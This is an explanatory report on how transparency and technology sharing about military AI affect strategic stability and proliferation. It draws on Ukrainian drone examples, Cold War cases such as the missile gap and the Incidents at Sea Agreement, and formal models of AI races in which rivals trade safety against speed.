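# Sharing military AI technology with rivals and allies: effects on strategic stability and proliferation

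## What is meant by openness about military AI, and by strategic stability?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan logistics, sort intelligence, find targets and steer drones. Most newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the examples. A government that owns such a system has to decide what to tell other states about it and whether to share it. Governments faced similar choices about nuclear weapons, and the central term in this debate, strategic stability, dates from that period.

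### What counts as military AI

Military AI has no clear boundary. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AI as a general-purpose technology with many military uses, more like the computer or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a submarine.

Logistics is the least dramatic use of military AI. For example, a program reads the sensors on a helicopter engine and predicts when a part will wear out, so that a spare can reach the base before the crew needs it.

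Ukraine's war with Russia provides real examples of most of the others. For intelligence analysis, Ukraine has Vezha, a tool that searches drone video and marks possible enemy targets. It runs on roughly 50,000 video streams, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Targeting support also includes advising what to do about targets once they are found. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data*, describes a tool, now in trials, that ranks artillery plans. Autonomous drones act on what they detect. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, reports that interceptor drones autonomously destroy Shahed-type drones (one-way attack aircraft that fly into their targets), and that one developer can automate 95 percent of the interception.

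The Ukraine-NATO early-warning model that Vivdych describes forecasts which types of drone will attack, where and in what time window. Nuclear early warning operates at a very different level. It watches for missile launches, and training a model to do this is much harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out that no large record of nuclear attacks exists, so a model would have to learn from simulations. In 1983 the older software of the Soviet system Oko wrongly showed an American attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement, might stop a future officer from doing the same.

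### Strategic stability

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined strategic stability as a situation in which no country has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). Analysts usually divide the idea into crisis stability, where nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first once a confrontation is under way, and arms-race stability, where they have little incentive to build up their arms quickly.

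Both parts depend on whether each side trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the reasoning in 1960. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's on the ground, striking first has advantages, and each side has to worry that the other is considering it.

In a hypothetical example, two states each keep 100 missiles in silos whose locations both know. Each missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the silo it targets. An attacker needs 34 missiles to aim one warhead at every enemy silo, which leaves it with 66 missiles and its victim with about ten. Both sides can calculate this, so in a severe enough crisis each has a reason to strike first.

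If each missile instead carries a single warhead, the attacker must fire all 100 of its missiles to reduce its victim's arsenal to ten, and has none left. If the missiles keep their three warheads but each side moves half of its arsenal onto submarines that nobody can find, at least 50 missiles survive any first strike. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, notes that the United States used the single-warhead argument in its 2010 nuclear policy review. He adds that this arithmetic captures only part of the problem, because fear, bad advice and poor communication also push leaders towards striking first, and these can't be counted the way missiles can.

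Acton treats the two kinds of stability as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move weapons it already has over months, or build more over years. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came close to its east coast. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have sent missiles to Cuba partly because he learned in early 1962 that the United States had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer.

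Some officials use "strategic stability" more broadly, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even generally peaceful relations. Acton finds Russian usage especially loose. Critics of the narrow meaning object that wars begin for political reasons, not because of how a state bases its missiles. Acton accepts this but keeps the narrow meaning because an already severe dispute becomes more dangerous when either side feels it must shoot first. That meaning is also the useful one for this report.

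AI matters to stability partly because it could make hidden forces easier to find. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. Horowitz describes this possibility but gives several reasons to doubt it. A launcher can move between the moment a drone spots it and the moment a missile arrives, and watching an ocean would take enormous numbers of sensors and better batteries, however good the software. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems, though he concedes that the evidence is still thin. A state's confidence in its forces matters as much as their actual ability to retaliate, because a state that doubts this ability may act as if it didn't have it.

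The same example shows the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations look threatening to the other. Suppose a state that fears submarine attacks on its ports lays sensors in a nearby strait and uses AI to sort the signals. Its rival's deterrent includes missile submarines that use the same strait. The rival thinks the sensors are there to hunt them, so it puts more of its land-based missiles on alert. The first state reads the alert as hostile and lays more sensors, though neither government intended to attack. One argument for openness is that secrecy makes such misreadings more likely.

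### What a state can share, and with whom

Openness covers both transparency and technology transfer. Transparency means revealing what a system is, what it can do or how its owner uses it, without handing it over. Technology transfer means giving another party the knowledge, data, software or equipment it needs to build or run a system. Confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their arms, mostly involve transparency or communication. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 is a classic example.

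There are many degrees of openness between issuing a press statement and delivering a weapon, as a hypothetical model that recognises attack drones can show. The model runs on small interceptors. It draws a box around anything in the air in a camera image, labels it (attack drone, bird, airliner) and gives a confidence score. Above a set score, the interceptor gives chase. To train the model, its owner needed many frames on which people had already drawn and labelled the boxes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a collection of visual and thermal images of Shahed-type drones for this purpose in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian firms tend to train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips aboard the drone.

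The owner issues a **statement of policy** saying that its interceptors will chase only uncrewed aircraft and that a person must approve any shot near a civilian flight path. The recipient learns what to expect if it believes the statement, but learns nothing about how to build the model.

The owner can disclose **facts about the model's capabilities**, for example that it spots a drone two kilometres away and catches nine in ten by day but six in ten in fog. The recipient can then estimate how well the defence works. AI companies publish comparable information in system cards, documents that set out a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) note in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that a card can convey this information without giving outsiders the model or the means to reconstruct it. They also note that outsiders struggle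 to check a card, and that military rivals have reasons to exaggerate or play down their capabilities.

**Incident reports.** If the model mistakes a neighbour's survey drone for an attacker and an interceptor rams it, a report on what went wrong can show the neighbour that this was an accident and help anyone with a similar model look for the same fault. Similar accidents have happened without modern AI. Horowitz recounts how, in 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. There is still no settled definition of a reportable AI incident, which Shoker and colleagues list among their open questions.

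The owner shares its safety and testing methods by explaining how it tests the model on images from a season and a region absent from its training, counts the errors and sets the score required to give chase. The recipient can use the same procedure to find and fix faults in its own model, making it safer but also better at hitting drones. Such a gain in capability as a side effect of safety work is called a capability externality. CNAS suggests that a state could limit this gain by describing its testing process in general terms and withholding the technical details.

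A state that receives labelled battlefield frames can train its own recognition model without spending years collecting data. But a state can also let others use its data without handing it over. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million annotated battlefield frames. Outside developers send their training code to a secure platform, where the training happens, and they cannot copy the footage. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) adds that Ukraine strips identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that this arrangement gives Kyiv a bargaining advantage, since it can withdraw permission later and partners need fresh footage as the war changes.

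A recipient of **model weights and code** can run the model on compatible drones almost at once and retrain it for other targets. The recipient can also test thousands of paint schemes and shapes against the model in private until one fools it. The owner cannot take the files back. If the owner publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it.

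A recipient of **complete systems** gets interceptors, cameras, chips and control stations, and probably instructors. It gains a working defence without needing engineers who could have built one. The instructors matter because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with experienced colleagues and can't get from a manual.

Sharing policy statements, facts about capabilities and incident reports counts as transparency, while sharing data, model weights and complete systems counts as transfer. Sharing testing methods can be either, because the outline of a procedure mostly reassures others but the details help them build systems.

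What a recipient gains also depends on who it is. A rival may have to face the system in battle. An ally expects to fight alongside the system but may leak what it learns. "The public" means citizens and researchers at home. Whatever a government publishes for them reaches every rival and armed group with an internet connection, so a state may prefer to tell a rival something privately. CNAS argues that direct military talks also let each side ask questions with less pressure to look strong in public.

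| What the owner shares | What a rival gains | What an ally gains | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of policy | A guide to when interceptors will fire | Rules to match in joint operations | A promise to hold the government to |
| Capability facts | The conditions in which its drones would get through | The gaps its own defences must cover | Evidence for debates on cost and risk |
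| Incident report | Grounds to treat a stray attack as an accident | Warning of a fault it may share | Knowledge of dangers to civilian aircraft |
| Testing methods | More dependable models of its own | Test results both armies can trust | Methods that outside experts can criticise and reuse |
| Data | Training material, and a view of what the owner's cameras see | A model trained on real combat | Training material for any company or armed group |
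| Weights and code | A copy to use and to practise against | A model to adapt to its own drones | A copy for airports and militias alike |
| Complete system | Hardware to use or take apart | A working defence, with reliance on the owner for parts and updates | On open sale, a defence for any buyer who can pay |

### Dual use and proliferation

The table includes an airport because drone recognition is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Under the agreement that gave Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, British authorities expect the first technology to guard a defence site and say later versions could protect airports, prisons, railways and energy infrastructure (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Dual use complicates sharing because a civilian exchange can have military value and export law can apply. Shoker and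 colleagues give the example of American arms-export rules, which restrict passing certain technical information to foreigners even when the purpose is to test a model for safety.

Proliferation can be horizontal or vertical. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to actors that did not have it, as when a militia downloads the recognition model and installs it on drones bought in a shop. Vertical proliferation occurs when actors that already have the weapon or capability enlarge their arsenals or deploy them in riskier ways. For example, a state might order ten times as many interceptors, or keep the same number but stop requiring a person to approve each shot.

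## How could openness make war or a reckless race less likely?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked on the joint American-British project to build an atomic bomb, made an early case for openness between nuclear rivals. In an open letter to the United Nations dated 9 June 1950, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he called for an "open world" where every country would know about social conditions, technical projects and military preparations in all the others.

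Bohr thought secrecy had helped cause the arms race. Several countries had secretly looked into atomic weapons because each feared falling behind. After the war, new barriers to information increased distrust, and United Nations talks on controlling atomic weapons made no progress. Bohr concluded that some openness had to come before any agreement. He wanted the countries that had pioneered the technology to propose mutual openness, since they had valuable information to offer. He admitted that this might look utopian. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled in a 1964 essay for The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. Bohr had therefore hoped to consult Moscow very early, while it was still an ally.

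Bohr asked for technology transfer as well as transparency. In a memorandum of March 1945, he called for universal access to full information about scientific discoveries and for international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones.

Proposals for military AI would require much less. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie and Kania suggested measures to correct misperceptions and clarify each side's policies and capabilities. A companion CSET article, *Great powers must talk to each other about AI* (January 2020), proposes steps that begin with common definitions and dialogues and end with channels for sharing research that makes accidents less likely. Later in 2020, in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz,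 Kahn and Mahoney took Cold War confidence-building measures as a model, but warned that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them. The 2021 CNAS paper, which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre, has the longest list of options, including a code of conduct, rules for encounters between autonomous systems and a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control.

China's government raised the same danger in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the loss of mutual trust (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Openness might reduce this problem, but the warning doesn't commit China to disclosing anything.

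Governments have since taken up some of these ideas. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding code that, by Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Governments have made less progress on rules for encounters between autonomous systems. Horowitz was still proposing such rules in March 2026, and two months later CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) urged both leaders to agree on ways to prevent accidents.

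These proposals draw on five ideas about how openness prevents a war or slows a race. Each idea depends on a different kind of information and different assumptions, so one can be right even if another is wrong.

### Correcting overestimates of a rival

A state that knows little about its rival's weapons may assume the worst and build more of its own. If the rival reveals a smaller force than expected, the state has less reason to build more. The usual example is the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

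The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first two satellites within weeks. The US Central Intelligence Agency's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), traces how American estimates then changed. In December 1957, analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. Their September 1961 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50. Even the lower estimate was too high. In a later estimate, also published by the State Department, analysts concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile on only four launchers, all at one complex.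 The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor from abroad. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 briefing note that evidence on production and deployment was fragmentary and that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. Defence planners needed numbers, so the analysts supplied them. They reasoned that missile sites might exist even without firm evidence of them, and they assumed that Soviet leaders would quickly build a weapon so useful to them.

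Meanwhile, in March 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines, most of them after the estimates had fallen sharply. Better information might have led to a smaller programme if it had come in 1957, but it didn't stop the one already under way in 1961. A false fear therefore enlarged the US arsenal, but it also made the arsenal more stable in one respect, because the new weapons were harder to destroy than exposed bombers and early missiles.

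The missile gap suggests that accurate information matters, but it gives less reason to think that states will volunteer it. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the overestimate because looking strong was useful to Moscow. According to a later CIA study (1975), spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the gap in late 1961. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite had begun to reduce the uncertainty in August 1960. If the Soviet Union had announced that it had four launchers, American analysts would probably have suspected a trick.

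True information can also make governments more afraid. The September 1961 estimate removed most of the supposed ICBM threat to American cities and bases. But it also confirmed, with more confidence than before, that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so governments in Bonn and Paris had little reason to feel relieved. A government that learned its rival had planned for a first strike would probably become more afraid as well.

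Similar overestimates seem likely with AI. The CSET article notes that militaries tend to judge each other by worst-case possibilities. Outsiders can watch a demonstration of an autonomous drone much as the CIA watched missile tests, but it's harder for them to learn how many units have the software or how well crews use it. CNAS expects the shift from hardware to software to make military strength harder to judge, though it allows that AI-assisted spying could make it easier. Boasting adds to the problem. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* advises states against claiming that AI gives them a decisive advantage or announcing that they are in an AI arms race, because rivals will conclude that they have to deploy quickly too.

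One objection is that software can change too quickly for shared information to stay accurate. A count of missile silos stays roughly right for a while because a silo takes months or years to build, but an engineer can change what a drone does overnight with an update. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a reasonable answer. Military advantage depends on fitting a technology into training, doctrine and routine, and organisations do that slowly, so an agreement reached today would cover capabilities that take years to settle. (Horowitz directs Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, so this isn't an independent check on his work.) This answer works better for some facts than for others. A description of how an army trains its drone operators might stay accurate for years, but the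 score at which an interceptor gives chase might be out of date by the time a rival reads it.

### Removing the pressure to field untested systems

A state might cut short its safety tests because it believes its rival is doing the same. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. It suggests that competitive pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. It also notes that in the Second World War Germany diverted money to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended.

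Suppose state A needs 18 months to test an autonomous interceptor properly. Its analysts think state B will field one in 12 months, so A cuts its testing to 12 months. B notices and cuts its own to nine. If both had originally planned to test for 18 months, they could have finished testing had they exchanged schedules and believed each other. But suppose B started earlier and really will finish in 12 months. A would then learn from the exchange that it's six months behind, which would give it a stronger reason to hurry than it had before. Openness slows a race driven by misperception, but it can speed up a race in which one side really is ahead. Researchers have used formal race models to study how the outcome depends on how close the competitors are and how much each fears losing.

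The argument also assumes that a military rushes because it fears its rival. Horowitz doubts that this fear is as powerful as others suggest, because militaries want weapons that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't. The CNAS paper is more pessimistic, noting that accidents are routine in military life, even in training, so commanders may accept more of them to keep up. Both can be true at different times. A peacetime army has little to lose from another six months of testing, while an army that is losing ground might field a half-tested drone regardless of what it knows about the enemy's procedures.

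CNAS discusses the option of sharing only the outline of a testing process. This has an American precedent, since the United States promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons but doesn't publish the reviews. But an outline doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Sharing more brings back the problem of capability externalities, and Imbrie and Kania accept that cooperation on safety could help a competitor deploy AI sooner. So a state has to decide whether it would rather face a rival's drones when they are reliable or unreliable. Near a disputed border in peacetime, unreliable drones may well be worse, because a malfunction could start a war that neither side wanted.

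### Preventing accidents that look like attacks

If an autonomous drone fires on a foreign patrol boat, the other government has to work out whether somebody ordered it. CNAS points out that human crews pose this problem too, since they sometimes disobey or misunderstand orders. Autonomous systems make it worse because they follow their programming even where that no longer makes sense, whereas a sailor can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". If the drone has lost its radio link, its owner also can't call it back after the leaders have agreed to stop.

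US and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Openness can help before or after an incident. Beforehand, a state can tell its rival where its drones will operate and how they will react if someone approaches them. Afterwards, it can explain what went wrong, but the explanation is harder to rely on. The state may not know within minutes why its own software acted as it did, and a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The rival can check advance notice by watching whether the drones keep their distance as promised, without needing to see their code. For this reason, CNAS raises the possibility of rules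 about outward behaviour, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

That agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between warships, gave crews ways to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and set up regular consultations between the two sides. CNAS refers to its "perceived success". Horowitz, writing five years later, judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

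It's hard to be more precise than that. The two governments signed the agreement in the same year as the SALT I arms control accord, when relations were improving generally, so dangerous encounters might have become less frequent anyway. They had been negotiating it since 1967, which suggests that both already wanted fewer incidents. Nobody can tell how many wars it prevented, if any, and the superpowers had also avoided war with each other before 1972. Researchers also have no similar pair of rival navies without such an agreement to use as a comparison.

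The effect of Open Skies is also hard to judge. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory, but Moscow refused. CNAS lists the Open Skies Treaty among the measures the Cold War rivals took, but states signed it only in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it can't explain why the rivals avoided war with each other during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow also had spy satellites by then. They probably learned less from the flights than smaller members without satellites did, and it's hard to separate any reassurance the flights gave them from what the satellites already provided.

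Later agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014. Dangerous encounters continued, though there might have been more without the agreements. Several agreements between India and China on their disputed border didn't prevent deadly clashes in 2020. Yet soldiers on both sides mostly fought without firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced the number of deaths. This is better evidence that agreements can affect behaviour than a general fall in tension would be, because what the soldiers did matched a specific and unusual rule.

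All these cases concern ships, aircraft and soldiers that commanders already understood. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states lack combat experience with new military technology and so can't be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. They see talks between rivals partly as a faster way to find out. The American and Soviet navies knew what a dangerous manoeuvre looked like before they agreed to avoid it, but there is less agreement about what counts as provocative behaviour by a drone swarm.

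### Easing the fear of a decisive surprise

A state may attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose it believes that within two years a rival's AI will be able to find all its missile submarines. It would then lose its ability to retaliate, so it has a reason to fight now. Less drastically, it might adopt launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an incoming attack) or give local commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. If the rival could show that its submarine-hunting AI doesn't work, the state would have much less reason to take any of these steps.

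Some writers expect far more powerful AI to create the same temptation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that a great power about to build superintelligent AI could give its rivals a motive for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats this as an example of hype about military AI. Ten months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue that the White House named after superintelligence, so governments at least take the subject seriously. One reason to make the facts known is that a leader who believes an exaggerated claim can still act on it.

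But a state can reveal what it has much more easily than it can prove that it has nothing else. In 1960, American analysts couldn't rule out missiles in the parts of the Soviet Union they hadn't photographed. A secret AI model is even harder to rule out because it needs no launch site, and a government that fears its rival has one may take an unusually frank disclosure as a distraction.

The effect of openness also depends on how safe the recipient feels. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. He thinks such trust may be one reason senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear systems. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting because they have more reason to fear losing their forces in a first strike. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater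 drone, could come from a belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's.

Suppose a state truthfully reveals that its AI can track mobile missile launchers about half the time. A country with a large submarine fleet can accept this calmly, but one whose whole deterrent consists of 30 mobile launchers would learn that about half of them may be exposed. The second country might disperse its launchers, put them on higher alert or let a computer order retaliation. But if it had previously believed the figure was 90%, the same disclosure would probably have reassured it.

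Insecure states also have less reason to join in. Horowitz expects them to be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches, because an automatic response protects them if an attack kills their leaders. CNAS adds that giving up such a system might even be dangerous, because leaders who are certain of retaliation can wait when a warning is unclear, but without that certainty they may launch for fear of being killed first. So openness will probably come most easily from secure states, which need reassurance least.

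Horowitz also expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until experience shows them what it can do. As an example of too little trust, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. The early period worries him most, since leaders might rely on a faulty warning system or take risks in a crisis because they think AI surveillance gives them an edge. His main remedy is to train the people who use AI. If states also shared their test failures, foreign leaders might sooner give up some of their illusions, including the belief that a rival is about to become unbeatable. All this is still theory, since militaries have only begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

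### Showing restraint at a cost

Openness could also reassure a rival, whatever information is disclosed, if an aggressive government would lose too much by disclosing it. Peaceful and aggressive governments would both announce that their AI is purely defensive, so a rival learns very little from that announcement. But a state that reveals that its interceptors miss four in ten drones in fog gives up an advantage. A state that never planned to start a war could bear that loss, but it would be much worse for one that did, since the victim would know when to send its drones in reply.

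Bohr's proposal was partly like this, because he wanted the countries with the most valuable information to offer it first. The Soviet Union came closer in practice in the late 1980s. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes several initiatives that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, started them between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel credits this "nuclear glasnost" with helping to end the nuclear arms race. This is plausible, but Gorbachev was changing much else about Soviet policy in the same years, and Western governments had many other signs that he was sincere.

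Current AI measures require little of the governments that join them. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and incident channel the United States and China agreed to in 2026 restrain neither side's AI and have no verification or enforcement. They could still help with accidents, but joining them reveals little about either government's intentions. Public promises have the same weakness. CNAS suggests backing statements about careful testing with large investments in it, and warns that a state that preaches AI ethics while visibly ignoring them damages its own credibility. Painted or electronic markings that show how autonomous a drone is would be easy to fake, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing lets the other pilot see the missiles underneath.

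Even an honest signal that requires a real sacrifice can fail. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese participants saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis. But a state that reveals a weakness to reassure its rival should consider that the rival may misread the gesture and remember the weakness.

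## Is a race safer when each side knows the other's capabilities?

Two states that exchange testing schedules might both relax, or one might learn that it is behind and start to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on how close the states are in capability, how much each would lose if the other won, and how reliably a small lead wins the race. In a formal model, researchers can vary these factors one at a time.

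*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a race to create a very powerful AI to conclude that the danger increases as competitors know more about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and applies it to states racing for a dangerous military technology. It finds that knowledge of the rival often makes the race safer.

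### The model

Two states each start with a capability x, which represents their money, engineers and existing technology. Each state's x is random and equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

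If μ is small, a state that cuts corners can easily overtake a more capable one, but if μ is large, the two states' capabilities are usually too far apart for cutting corners to change who wins.

Winning with a technology that works is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins and its technology works, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins. At η = 0.9, a state values its rival's success at 0.1, only slightly more than a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is therefore:

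s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(2 wins)

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker performer win sometimes. Writing k for performance, they use a logistic rule:

P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, which Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

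Both papers compare three conditions. With no information, neither state knows any capability, including its own. With private information, each state knows only its own capability. With public information, each knows both. In each condition, the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither state could gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to the no-information condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

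### When the better performer always wins

Suppose first that information is public and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the laggard overtake it. To draw level, the laggard must choose a safety level Δ below the leader's. So if the leader chooses s, the laggard can win and get just under s − Δ, or stand aside and get (1 − η)s. It stands aside as long as

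(1 − η)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/η.

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, so s = min(1, Δ/η). With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. A lead of 0.9 or more allows complete safety. If the states are exactly tied, neither takes any precautions.

The average risk depends on how often each gap occurs. For two capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, a gap of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are the most common. Multiplying this by the chance of disaster, 1 − Δ/η, and adding up over all gaps from 0 to η gives, for μ ≥ η:

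public risk = ∫₀^η (1 − Δ/η) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

At η = 0.9 and μ = 3 this is 0.30 − 0.03, or 27%. At μ = 1 it is 0.90 − 0.27, or 63%.

With private information, a state has to choose its safety knowing only its own x. Assume for now that more capable states perform better, so that a state wins whenever its rival is less capable, which happens with probability x/μ. If it cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, it loses ε × x/μ, because in the races it would have won anyway the technology is now less safe. In return it overtakes some rivals that are slightly more capable. Those rivals also choose slightly more safety, so each extra unit of capability raises their performance by only 1 − s′, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The cut therefore wins an extra ε/((1 − s′)μ) of races. Each extra win is worth ηs, the difference between winning (s) and losing to an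 almost identical rival ((1 − η)s). In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

ηs/(1 − s′) = x

Substituting s = ax gives ηa = 1 − a, so a = 1/(η + 1). Since safety can't exceed 1, the solution is s = min(1, x/(η + 1)). Performance then rises with capability, as assumed.

The winner is the more capable state, and the larger of two such capabilities has density 2x/μ². Multiplying by the risk 1 − s and adding up gives two formulas:

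private risk = (η + 1)²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ η + 1

private risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(η + 1)) if μ < η + 1

At η = 0.9, the first formula gives 3.61/27, or 13%, for μ = 3. The second gives 1 − 2/5.7, or 65%, for μ = 1.

With no information about capabilities, both states choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. A state that cuts its safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 but wins an extra ε/μ of races, each worth ηs. The loss and gain balance when s = μ/(2η), and safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(2η)). The table shows the chance of disaster in all three conditions at η = 0.9.

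| Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When μ = 3, public knowledge of capabilities doubles the risk compared with private information. With public knowledge, the risk comes from races where the gap in capability is below 0.9. These make up 51% of races, and their average risk is 53%. With private information, the winner cuts corners only if both states have a capability below 1.9. This happens in 40% of races, and their average risk is one third. As μ grows, the chance that the two states are close in capability falls roughly as 1/μ, while the chance that both are weak falls faster, as 1/μ². When μ = 1, nearly every race is close, and public knowledge slightly reduces the risk because a state that learns it has a comfortable lead can take more precautions.

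Lower enmity changes the comparison more. At η = 0.3 and μ = 1, the risk is 27% with public information and 49% with private information. If a laggard finds its rival's victory tolerable, a small capability gap is enough to make it stop competing.

According to the formulas, when μ ≥ η + 1, public information is more dangerous than private information if μ exceeds ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η). Emery-Xu and colleagues print (η + 1)³ instead of (η + 1)², apparently by mistake, since the square follows from the risk formulas that Armstrong and colleagues published. At η = 0.9, the printed version puts the threshold at μ = 2.84, but the two risks actually cross at about 1.44. That value is below η + 1, so it comes from the second private-risk formula.

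### When luck matters

Luck weakens the incentive to cut safety, because each cut wins fewer extra races. For example, when two states know they are equally capable, the best safety level for each is s = min(1, 2/(mη)). At η = 0.9, both are completely safe up to about m = 2.2. Their safety then falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

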